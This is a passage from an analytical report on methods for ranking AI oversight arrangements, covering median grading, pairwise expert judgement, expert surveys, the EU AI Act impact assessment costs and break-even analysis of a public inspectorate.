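The inspectorate wins. Adding a worse copy of B can't change this, because each arrangement's median depends only on its own grades. But if running cost were "excellent" for B and "very good" for C, the evaluators would win because their median would rise to "very good", even though the order on every criterion would stay the same. The grades therefore add information to the rankings.

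That information is reliable only if "good" represents about the same level of merit for access as for running cost. Officials would have to agree on this in advance, perhaps with written examples of each grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Morreau's result that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of the impossibility returns. The same is presumably true if the grades for different criteria are unrelated.

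The median also doesn't depend on how bad the worst grade is. This protects the result against a single mistaken grade, which is one of Boyer-Kassem's reasons for recommending the median. But the inspectorate would still win even if a "poor" grade for running cost meant that the government couldn't afford it, so arrangements should have to meet a minimum standard before their medians are compared.

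### When two arrangements stay unranked

Officials may still be unable to say whether, for example, a mandated audit or embedded evaluators would be better overall. This doesn't make the two equally good. If they were, a small saving on one would make it the better option, but an unranked pair can remain unranked after such a saving. The philosopher Ruth Chang builds on this point in her small-improvement argument.

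Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, but Chang disagrees. She suggests starting with a version of one option that is clearly worse than the other, such as a scheme under which a single embedded evaluator sees only published documents. The two are comparable, since the audit is better. The next step is to improve the evaluator's access a little at a time. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the full scheme must also be comparable with the audit. If the full scheme is not better than the audit, worse than it or equal to it, there must be a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

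The claim about small steps is the weak point. By similar reasoning, a single grain of sand would be a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The philosopher John Broome and others therefore attribute hard comparisons to vagueness. "Better overall" has borderline cases, just as "heap" does, so explaining hard comparisons doesn't require a fourth relation.

If first, second and third place in the illustrative table without A earn 2, 1 and 0 points, the audit beats the evaluators exactly when access has less than a third of the weight. Officials might consider any weight from 20 to 50 per cent reasonable. Reducing the audit's fee slightly would shift the dividing line a little, but the line would stay inside that range, so neither option would become clearly better. This is how vagueness would explain the result of the small-improvement argument. If that explanation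 is right, officials could make their standard more precise by adopting one weight, provided they also use it in later decisions. If the two options are instead on a par, a more precise weight would create a false winner, and the government would do better to admit that it is choosing between two acceptable options.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that one arrangement is better and nobody has the evidence to show it. This is probably common in AI oversight, where researchers have measured little. A trial can resolve ignorance but not parity. It can resolve vagueness only if the results are so one-sided that every reasonable weight favours the same option. Before declaring two arrangements on a par, an analyst should ask what evidence would change the comparison and how much it would cost to get.

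A government may have to act before then. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. The two are the same in a complete ranking, but a partial ranking can have maximal options that are not optimal. If the four arrangements in the illustrative table are ranked only by dominance, all are maximal and none is optimal. A government that waited for an optimal arrangement would never choose one, and developers would meanwhile operate without oversight, which may be worse than any of the four.

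Choosing a maximal arrangement avoids this paralysis, but it doesn't work with the majority rule. Under that rule, B, C and D each lose to another arrangement and A loses to all three, so none is maximal.

### Switches that end somewhere worse

A choice that is reasonable on its own can be part of a bad sequence. Suppose a government replaces a mandated audit that costs $5 million a year with embedded evaluators (the figures here are invented). The two are unranked, so the switch is permissible. Two years later, it replaces the evaluators with an audit that has the same access and independence as the old one but costs $5.5 million a year. This audit is also unranked against the evaluators, because a small difference in cost doesn't settle the comparison, so the second switch is permissible too. The government now pays $500,000 a year more for the same oversight it had at the start, plus whatever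 it spent on the two switches.

The majority rule is worse because it recommends switches instead of only permitting them. A government that followed it would replace the mandated audit with an inspectorate, the inspectorate with evaluators, and the evaluators with the mandated audit. If each change cost $1 million, the government would have spent $3 million to return to the arrangement it started with, and the rule would then recommend the same switches again.

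A government can protect itself by keeping a record of the arrangements it has given up and refusing any new one dominated by a former arrangement that is still available. In the example, this would rule out the $5.5 million audit if the old audit could be restored. If the old firm has closed and no one else offers its price, the record doesn't help, and the expensive audit may be a reasonable choice among those that remain. The government could then have avoided the loss only by considering, before the first switch, what going back would cost.

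Williamson's remediableness rule would also prevent the drift, because nobody can show an expected net gain from moving to an unranked arrangement. However, it again favours whichever arrangement came first.

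## Comparative judgements by experts

To rank the four oversight arrangements, a government can take some running costs from accounts, but nobody has measured how independent the arrangements are, so it would probably ask experts. It could ask them to score each arrangement, say from 1 to 10, or it could use comparative judgement, which means asking them which of two options is better.

### Scores and pairs

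People use scales differently, and asking them for comparisons removes some of that difference. Suppose two officials score arrangements for overall merit. A strict official gives the embedded evaluators (C) 5 and the public inspectorate (D) 6. A generous official gives the mandated audit (B) 7 and the evaluators 8. The average scores are 7 for B, 6.5 for C and 6 for D, which puts B first and D last. But the strict official prefers D to C and the generous one prefers C to B, so their comparisons together put D first and B last. The difference in strictness would have cancelled out if both officials had scored all three arrangements, but experts often answer only the questions they know something about.

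Scores contain more information than comparisons, because two scores can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. Comparisons therefore give better results only if people make them with less error. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments in which single scores often contained significantly more noise, or random error, than single comparisons. The comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows mathematically that, with enough answers, the better method depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the options can differ, but not on the number of options or answers. A ministry could therefore run a small pilot that repeats some questions to see how much the answers change.

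In social science, a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery found that paired comparisons measured several concepts more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites this result but warns that studies of paired comparisons often don't test them against an adequate scoring method. It is plausible that paired comparisons would also be more reliable for judging AI oversight, but this needs testing.

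The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for four arrangements to 351 for 27. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out that a comparison, like any ranking, doesn't show whether the winner is good. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) recommends combining ratings with pairwise comparisons, because ratings take little effort and quickly give a rough order but don't separate the best options well. Officials with a long list could score every arrangement, then compare only the highest-scoring ones in pairs.

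### From votes on pairs to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained how to turn such votes into a scale. He assumed that a person's impression of an option varies around an average, following a bell curve. Nearly everyone prefers the same option when the two averages are far apart, but the votes split when the averages are close, because the variation often reverses the order. The share of votes each option receives can therefore be used to estimate how far apart the averages are, relative to the variation. Thurstone used the method to scale the seriousness of crimes, which has no physical unit.

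Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each option i has a positive score s_i, and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The analyst looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, since doubling every score doesn't change the probability of any vote. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) uses this model to rank programs that control robots.

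Suppose 75 per cent of judges prefer C to B and 60 per cent prefer D to C. C's score is then three times B's (75 ÷ 25), and D's is 1.5 times C's (60 ÷ 40). If B scores 1, C scores 3 and D scores 4.5. The model predicts that about 82 per cent of judges (4.5 ÷ 5.5) will prefer D to B. Thurstone's bell curve gives the same figure after rounding.

A vote between D and B can refute this prediction. If a separate group of 100 judges votes on each pair, a 70 per cent vote for D could differ from the prediction by chance, partly because the 75 and 60 per cent figures are also estimates. A 60 per cent vote for D would be much harder to explain by chance, and the analyst should then reject the model for these judges. A clear majority for B would complete a voting cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

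One likely cause of such a failure is that experts think about cost when comparing one pair and independence when comparing another. Asking about one criterion at a time reduces this problem. With six pairs and three criteria, each expert would answer 18 questions.

How ties are counted can also change the scores. *RobotArena ∞* leaves ties out, while *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) counts each tie as one vote for each side. If 8 experts prefer C, 2 prefer B and 90 see no difference, C gets 80 per cent of the votes without the ties but only about 52 per cent with them. Reporting only the 80 per cent would hide that most experts saw no difference.

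The resulting scale measures how much judges agree, not how much costs differ. Suppose invoices show that one audit costs $5 million and another $5.1 million. Every judge will say that the second costs more, which the model can fit only with an infinite ratio of scores. Now suppose an inspectorate costs $50 million more than an audit but keeps such poor accounts that only 75 per cent of judges get the order right. The model gives a ratio of 3, so the $50 million gap appears smaller than the $100,000 one. Better accounts from the inspectorate would widen the gap on the scale without changing any cost.

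### What experts have ranked

Surveys on AI governance have mostly used scores and shortlists. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts in August 2024, before any of the American laws and schemes for outside auditors described earlier. The experts considered 27 measures that developers could take and stated how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

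| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's own tests | 63–83% |
| Risk committees and internal audit at the developer | 59–79% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their ten measures. This is evidence that experts in 2024 wanted outsiders to check models, but it doesn't show which arrangement they would prefer. The survey's definition allowed either a government or an independent third party to do the audit, so supporters of private audits and supporters of a public inspectorate could both select it. Respondents also had to assume that the law required every measure, that developers carried it out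 well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions exclude an auditor chosen by the company and remove many of the doubts that distinguish the other arrangements. Uuk and colleagues add that the survey didn't fully consider costs, and that experts can agree a measure would work without supporting its adoption.

Answers like these also depend on how the survey describes each option. The published list gives "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" the same description, although a safety case is normally a structured argument that a system is safe. If respondents saw that wording, they could tell the two apart only by their titles. A survey of oversight arrangements could avoid such problems by describing each arrangement under the same headings: who checks, with what access, who pays, and what follows from a bad finding. A supporter of each arrangement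 could then check its description. Consistent descriptions still wouldn't correct for differences in track record. Experts know of many failures by public inspectors but few by embedded evaluators, because embedded evaluation has hardly begun.

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers before revising their own. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a version called a Policy Delphi with 29 European experts in mid-2024. The first round was designed to find the issues on which they disagreed most, and its questions covered feasibility as well as desirability. That distinction would be useful for comparing oversight arrangements, since all the experts could prefer a public inspectorate that would be impossible to staff.

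*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. On average, they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

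The worst risks had nearly identical average severity scores. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49 out of 5, although their estimated chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6 to 21.5 per cent. Comparing these risks in pairs might have separated them better.

The experts also rated how much responsibility each group should have for dealing with each risk. Across most risks, developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, while affected members of the public received 2 or 3. These ratings are consistent with any arrangement that puts duties on developers and gives a public body a role, but they don't show which arrangement works best, because the experts didn't rate individual measures. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic" measures brief,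 so respondents may have imagined quite different policies.

Their definition of consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. Experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent when it was "moderately vulnerable". The definition explains part of this gap. If the median is the top rating, at least half of the answers must be that rating, but a rating in the middle of the scale can be the median with fewer than half.

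### Six arrangements rated by one analyst

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared whole governance arrangements instead of single measures. The study, from April 2026, rates six cases on six dimensions:

- **Legitimacy:** the people affected could accept the reasons given for decisions.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences.
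- **Corrigibility:** outsiders can correct or halt the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** the people affected can challenge decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** authority lies at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- **Resilience:** the arrangement can survive the failure of one part.

| Case | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
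| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
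| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Nuclear safeguards are on the list because people often propose them as a model for AI oversight. The UK institute tests advanced models but can't require access to them or block a release.

Although these labels shouldn't be added up, some of the cases can still be ranked by dominance. Medical-device regulation and nuclear safeguards each dominate both the UK institute and the voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act and the governance of sentencing software have identical ratings, and each dominates the voluntary commitments. The other eight of the 15 pairs remain unranked.

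The pattern favours oversight with legal powers, but the cases involve different kinds of AI. Medical regulators mostly assess narrow software that their reviewers can understand, while the voluntary commitments cover the most capable models. Rost acknowledges that six cases aren't enough to separate the effect of weak institutions from that of more capable AI. The ratings were also made before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

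Rost gives the evidence for each rating and says the most important next step is for independent raters to repeat the work. Changing a single rating can alter the ranking. The voluntary commitments rate "strained" on corrigibility because developers can correct their own systems, but Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably choose "failing". The UK institute would then dominate the commitments. Rost also calls the EU AI Act's resilience borderline. If it were rated "strained", the governance of sentencing software would dominate the Act.

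The six dimensions come from a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), in which Rost treats each as necessary, so an arrangement that fails on any one is inadequate. A single mistaken rating of "failing" is therefore enough to disqualify an arrangement, which makes independent checks even more important.

A second rater who assigned labels at random, using each as often as Rost did, would match about 11 of Rost's 36 ratings. A rater who matched 24 would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. More raters would show which ratings are disputed, and V-Dem, a project that measures democracy around the world, uses a statistical model to allow for such disagreements. But raters who rely on the same reports can repeat the same mistakes, and raters who agree on the facts may still disagree about where "adequate" ends and "strained" begins.

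### Rankings that depend on the state of the world

Experts who agree on how every option works can still rank the options differently because they expect different futures. This happens with three broad strategies for governing very advanced AI. Cooperative development relies on national laws and international agreements that favour trustworthy developers and spread defensive uses of AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take control of AI development and race to stay ahead. A global moratorium stops development beyond a certain level of capability.

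The best strategy depends on how hard it is to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend (alignment), and on how soon AI could replace a human remote worker at any economically important task.

| Alignment | Time until such AI | Strategy with the best case | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or hard | More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Regulation and research have time to work |
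| Easy | Less than 5 years | Strategic advantage | Countries have little time to cooperate, and misuse is a pressing danger |
| Very hard | Less than 20 years | Global moratorium | Nobody could control the AI, whoever built it first |

These ratings are judgements, and they assume that all three strategies are possible and that the person choosing has no other reason to prefer one. Someone who thinks a race could start a war would rate strategic advantage lower in every row. The boundaries are also uncertain, and a moratorium might be best even with easy alignment if the time left were extremely short.

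A survey that doesn't specify the conditions can hide strong agreement. Suppose 80 per cent of experts would prefer embedded evaluators to a mandated audit if models changed every week, but only 20 per cent would if models changed once a year. If half of the respondents assume weekly changes and half assume yearly ones, the survey will probably show a tie. *RoboArena* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model assumes identical conditions for every comparison, although a specialised robot program may win on some tasks and lose overall. A survey on oversight should therefore state the conditions in each question and ask separately how likely they are.

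Ranking the arrangements under each condition may not show which is better overall, even when the probability of each condition is known. In an invented example, models have a 70 per cent chance of changing slowly and a 30 per cent chance of changing fast. Under slow change, the audit leads to losses of $10 million a year and the evaluators to $12 million. Under fast change, the audit leads to losses of $60 million and the evaluators to $20 million. The expected loss is $25 million for the audit and $14.4 million for the evaluators, so the evaluators are better. But if the audit's losses under fast change were only $22 million, its expected loss would fall to $13.6 million and the audit would be better, even though the rankings and probabilities would be the same.

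A government doesn't need these calculations if one option ranks first in every state of the world and choosing it doesn't change how likely each state is. Strategic advantage doesn't meet the second condition, because a race could bring advanced AI sooner. The choice also affects what a government can do later. Moving from cooperation to a moratorium mainly requires stricter rules, whereas a country that has raced its rivals may find it hard to regain their trust. A government unsure about the future therefore has a reason to prefer cooperation, even if another strategy ranks slightly higher in the future it thinks most likely.

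### Interested experts and shared mistakes

Experts often have a stake in the result. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether an AI provider or the organisation using its model should have the final say over important actions the AI takes. Wang, who is affiliated with the company Ond Holdings, rates control by the user organisation "strong" on five of six criteria, and control by the provider "strong" on only one, the ability to see dangers in advanced models.

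The affiliation doesn't show that any rating is wrong, and Wang accepts that providers should have strong authority over the release of dangerous models. But several criteria, such as sensitivity to local context, favour the user organisation almost by definition. An analyst who listed biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks as separate criteria could reverse the count. Rost also discloses a stake, as director of an organisation that studies the governance of highly capable AI.

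Disclosure helps readers judge a source but doesn't correct the ratings. A better remedy is to have people with opposing interests agree on the criteria before anyone rates the options, then publish the results for each group separately. These separate results are less reliable when a group is small. Industry made up 17.2 per cent of the experts Uuk and colleagues invited but only 7.9 per cent of those who answered. That was six people, so one person changing their mind would move the industry result by 17 percentage points. Excluding everyone with an interest would be worse, since it would remove most of the people who have seen from the inside how a developer works.

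Even a balanced panel can agree on a wrong answer. If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right answer and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they all relied on the same misleading report, the majority may be little more accurate than a single judge. The rounds of a Delphi study spread good arguments but make the final answers less independent. Analysts should therefore keep the first-round answers and compare them with the final ones.

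Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with excellent records do. The study's estimates are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, but only to within an order of magnitude. Estimates of 3 and 20 per cent would be consistent by that standard, yet they could justify very different spending on oversight.

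Organisers can test a panel by including some questions with known answers, such as which of two completed audits cost more or found more planted flaws. They can then give more weight to the experts who do well. This works only for things that someone has measured, and an expert who is good at estimating audit fees may be bad at spotting capture. Test questions also can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether a developer or its inspector deserves more blame for a hazard that both missed. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about who is responsible largely a matter of values, but disagreement about who is vulnerable largely factual.

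## How governments compare oversight options in impact assessments

Before proposing a law, officials often publish an impact assessment, which compares several options with each other and with leaving the law as it is. They face the same difficulty as the expert panels, but they must also recommend an option. They can usually put a monetary value on some of the costs but on very few of the benefits. The European Commission's 2021 assessment for the AI Act shows how they deal with this.

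### Five options for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists five options:

- **Option 1:** a voluntary label for AI systems that meet EU requirements
- **Option 2:** separate rules for particular uses of AI
- **Option 3:** mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment
- **Option 3+:** the same as option 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other uses
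- **Option 4:** mandatory requirements for all AI

The Commission preferred option 3+. All the options except option 2 use much the same requirements for data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. They differ mainly in how many systems they cover and whether compliance is compulsory.

Officials rated each option on how well it would achieve four objectives, and on efficiency, coherence with other EU policies, and proportionality. Their symbols run from 0 (the same as no new law) through + (partially better) and ++ (better) to +++ (much better). The table restates the judgments in the Commission's text, using symbols for the four objectives and words for the other criteria.

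| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3+ | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The symbols are ordinal, so officials shouldn't add them up, and they don't do so in their written reasoning. In a note under their table, they ask readers to read the symbols only vertically, apparently to prevent comparisons between marks on different criteria.

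Option 3+ dominates option 3, which dominates option 2, which dominates option 1, so 3+ can be preferred to the other three without adding up scores. Its lead over option 3, however, depends on one extra plus for the single market. Dominance does not rank option 4 against any of the others, because option 4 is the most effective on two objectives but fails on cost-effectiveness and proportionality.

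Adding up the plus signs for the four objectives would have put option 4 ahead, by 10 to 9. If the objectives had equal weight, option 4 would stay ahead under any other scoring in which more plus signs always meant a higher number. The Commission's case against option 4 must therefore depend on the other criteria or on giving the single market more weight.

All three of option 3+'s advantages over option 4 come from cost. Option 4 is neither cost-effective nor proportionate because it covers many systems that pose little risk, and it loses a plus on the single market because higher costs could reduce the number of AI products on offer. The table therefore counts one disadvantage three times. Option 4 would probably dominate option 3+ if it cost no more. The choice between them depends on whether option 4's extra safety and enforcement are worth the extra money, which can't be determined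 from the table's symbols.

### The costs in euros

The cost figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The study multiplies the estimated hours each requirement would take by an hourly wage. It assumes an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Maximum cost per system | Who pays |
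|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Developer |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Developers that don't follow standard practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | User |

The first three costs add up to €10,780. The Commission assumed that developers would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000. It put this at 4 to 5 per cent of development costs, although dividing by €170,000 gives 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. It applied its 4 to 5 per cent to a forecast of €65 billion in AI investment in 2025 and got about €3 billion for option 4. It expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk, so the compulsory part of option 3+ would cost €100 million to €500 million.

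Proving compliance adds to the cost of complying. The Commission estimated that an outside review of one system's documents would cost €3,000 to €7,500. Reviews would cost €1 billion to €3 billion in total under option 4, but about €100 million under option 3+, because most developers of high-risk systems would check their own.

Costs in euros can be added, unlike plus signs, but the total depends on what the analyst includes. The five costs in the table add up to €29,277, or 17 per cent of the cost of an average system. With the same investment forecast, that would raise the compliance cost of the high-risk rules to between €560 million and €1.7 billion. The lower published estimate leaves out users' costs and assumes that developers already test their products, while the higher one assumes that nobody already does any of the required work. A supporter and an opponent of the law could therefore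 cite figures from the same study that differ by a factor of more than four.

Officials compared their estimates with the cost of other rules to show that the burden was modest, but some of these comparisons suggest they underestimated it. Officials put the average assessment under the EU's machinery law at €275,000 and security certification in the Netherlands at €40,000. Assessing machines and security products may involve more physical or technical testing than reviewing documents does, but anyone who relies on the €7,500 figure should still explain why AI would be so much cheaper to assess.

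The same cost is also a heavier burden for a small company. The Commission estimated that a firm with fewer than ten employees adds about €69,000 of value a year, compared with €71.6 million for a large company. Compliance and an outside review for one system would cost €9,000 to €14,500, or 13 to 21 per cent of the small firm's yearly value added. For the large company, it would be at most about 0.02 per cent.

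These doubts do not change which of the two options costs more. Option 4 applies the same requirements to more systems, so it costs more whatever the price per system. If high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of the total and cost as much as others to bring into compliance, compliance costs about 7 to 20 times as much under option 4 as under the other option. The detailed study was needed only to estimate the costs in euros.

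### What the reviewers objected to

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), it did so because the draft didn't present a complete set of options or explain why officials had discarded some. The draft also didn't show clearly how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether those costs would keep small companies out of the market.

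The board approved a revised draft in March 2021, with the reservation that officials still hadn't clearly justified their cost figures or given sources for them. It asked them to explain where and why the figures differed from the supporting study. This criticism is serious because cost was the only thing that favoured option 3+ over option 4.

The benefits were even less certain. A summary attached to the board's opinion describes the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable", along with more beneficial uses of AI. Greater trust, legal certainty and wider adoption are "not directly quantifiable", meaning officials could calculate them only with much more data or many assumptions. The Commission defined efficiency as the ratio of costs to benefits, which nobody can calculate without a figure for the benefits, so "cost-effective" in the table is a judgement.

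The Commission's judgement may still be good. If it ranked the uses of AI correctly by risk, regulating the riskiest ones first brings the largest benefit for each euro spent. But the ranking doesn't show where to stop. The benefit of regulating one more system might fall below the cost after the riskiest 2 per cent of systems, or only after the riskiest 40 per cent.

Scores can also suggest differences between options that don't exist. For its later proposal on AI liability, the Commission compared options using multi-criteria analysis, a family of methods for rating options on several criteria. Reviewers told officials that two options were so similar that they should receive equal scores for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence, and that any other scoring would lack credibility. Reviewers can check whether similar options have similar scores without knowing the true size of any effect.

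### Who checks a high-risk system

The details of option 3 include the choice closest to the four arrangements in the running example. The Commission considered checks before a system goes on sale, inspections by public authorities afterwards, or both. It chose both as the most effective way to deal with the problems it had identified. That result was almost guaranteed, since two layers of checking will usually catch at least as much as one. It is harder to determine whether the second layer catches enough to justify its cost.

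The assessment includes a rough comparison of public spending. Officials expected authorities to need about the same resources with or without checks before sale. If checks were required, authorities would have to supervise the assessors but would have fewer incidents to deal with. This is plausible, but the cost of supervision and the savings from fewer incidents cancel out only if they are about the same size, and officials gave no figures for either.

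The Commission also judged that independent assessors would protect fundamental rights better than developers' internal checks. However, it required outside assessment only for remote biometric identification in public places and for AI in products that already needed it. Some of these developers could still check their own systems if they followed official technical standards, and most other high-risk developers would always check their own. Based on the Commission's figures, outside review of every high-risk system would cost €50 million to €450 million in total, compared with the €100 million it expected. The additional cost would be at most about €350 million, but the Commission didn't put a value on the additional protection in its assessment.

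The estimate for public staff is 1 to 25 full-time posts in each member state. Officials noted that data protection authorities usually have 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones. Twenty-five posts would therefore probably be too few for a large country, unless existing authorities did much of the work.

The assessment is of limited use for frontier AI. The average system in its calculations costs €170,000. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later, so the assessment includes no estimate of the Commission's costs for inspecting the developers of the most advanced models.

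### What the 2026 postponement implies

The EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

By the 2021 estimates, a year's delay saves at most €600 million in the costs of compliance and outside reviews. It also gives up a year of benefits, which the Commission had judged outweighed the costs. Someone who still accepted that judgement would postpone the rules only if waiting made them cheaper or more effective.

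Waiting for technical standards could lower the cost of compliance. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies, while one without a standard has to work out what the law's general requirements mean. In 2021, the Commission assumed that many of the standards would be ready within three to four years. If they are late, developers that comply on time will pay more than it estimated, even if its estimate was accurate for developers with standards.

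But lawmakers could also have postponed the rules because they thought the original estimate was too low, expected smaller benefits, or had come to care more about competition with other countries. The decision shows that they preferred later rules to earlier ones, but not which judgement changed or by how much.

The stated aims of the wider programme don't settle this either. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* describes six packages intended to reduce bureaucracy and remove contradictions between laws. For digital laws, the aims include fewer overlaps and consistent reporting requirements. Overlap is a real cost that the 2021 figures for a single law could easily miss, but aiming to reduce it doesn't establish how large it is.

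Comparing the hours developers spent on each requirement with the hours assumed in 2021 would provide better evidence. But few developers can have recorded their hours for requirements that don't yet apply, and those that prepared early may be the ones that find compliance easiest.

### A British assessment that relies on rankings

In its *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the UK Government summarises its comparison in two rankings. It expects option 2 to produce better outcomes than option 1 and to impose substantially lower burdens on businesses than option 3. Even if both rankings are correct, they don't show that option 2 is the best.

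| Option (invented figures) | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 million | £2 million | £8 million |
| 2 | £12 million | £6 million | £6 million |
| 3 | £30 million | £15 million | £15 million |

In this example, option 2 is the worst of the three, even though it has better outcomes than option 1 and much lower costs than option 3. Officials can present almost any middle option favourably by comparing its benefits with those of a weaker option and its costs with those of a stricter one. To justify choosing option 2, they would have to compare it with each alternative on both benefits and costs, and judge whether each additional benefit was worth its additional cost.

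### American guidance on effects without a price

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to make that judgement. Its main guidance on regulations is Circular A-4. OMB (2023) announced a new version to replace the one from September 2003. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing OMB to withdraw the new version and reinstate the 2003 one. A separate memorandum, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), restored the 1992 version of a related circular on federal programmes but did not change Circular A-4.

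Under the 2003 text, agencies should put a price on effects where they can. Where they can't, they should give any other figures they have, describe the remaining effects, and use professional judgement about how important these are. If the unpriced effects are likely to matter, the agency should carry out a threshold or break-even analysis, which means working out how large an unmeasured benefit must be to justify a known cost, then judging whether it is that large. The guidance applies to rules written by federal agencies, so it wouldn't bind a state legislature such as Illinois's.

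### A break-even analysis of a public inspectorate

Suppose a public inspectorate would cost $50 million a year more than a mandated audit, and that its main purpose is to prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of harm. The figures are invented. The inspectorate breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by

$50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

This is the same as preventing one such disaster every 2,000 years on average. The analyst only has to judge whether the reduction is above or below that threshold, not estimate it exactly.

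The risk reduction needed to break even depends on the size of the harm. The inspectorate has to lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, but of a $1 trillion disaster by only 0.005. Other effects also change the required reduction. For a $100 billion disaster, it would fall from 0.05 percentage points to 0.03 if inspectors also prevented $20 million of smaller harms a year. It would rise to 0.06 if their access instead raised the expected cost of leaked secrets by $10 million a year.

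The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation at OMB from 2009 to 2012, has defended break-even analysis. He argues that agencies often know enough to set an upper or lower bound on a benefit even when they can't estimate it, and that a bound may be all they need. The rule is justified if the lowest plausible benefit is above the break-even point, and unjustified if the highest is below it. If the break-even point falls between the two, the agency at least knows what it needs to find out.

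Critics can reply that nobody can estimate a probability this small. No record is long enough to show whether a disaster happens once in 1,500 years or once in 2,500, and AI changes too quickly for an old record to be much use. An official who already wants an inspectorate can say that the reduction is surely more than 0.05 percentage points, and an opponent can say the opposite. The calculation then only makes their existing views look precise.

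The objection is strong when someone has to judge the reduction directly, but weaker if the analyst separately estimates how likely the disaster is under the audit and what share of such disasters the inspectors would prevent.

| Yearly chance of disaster under the audit | Share that inspectors must prevent to break even |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Impossible |

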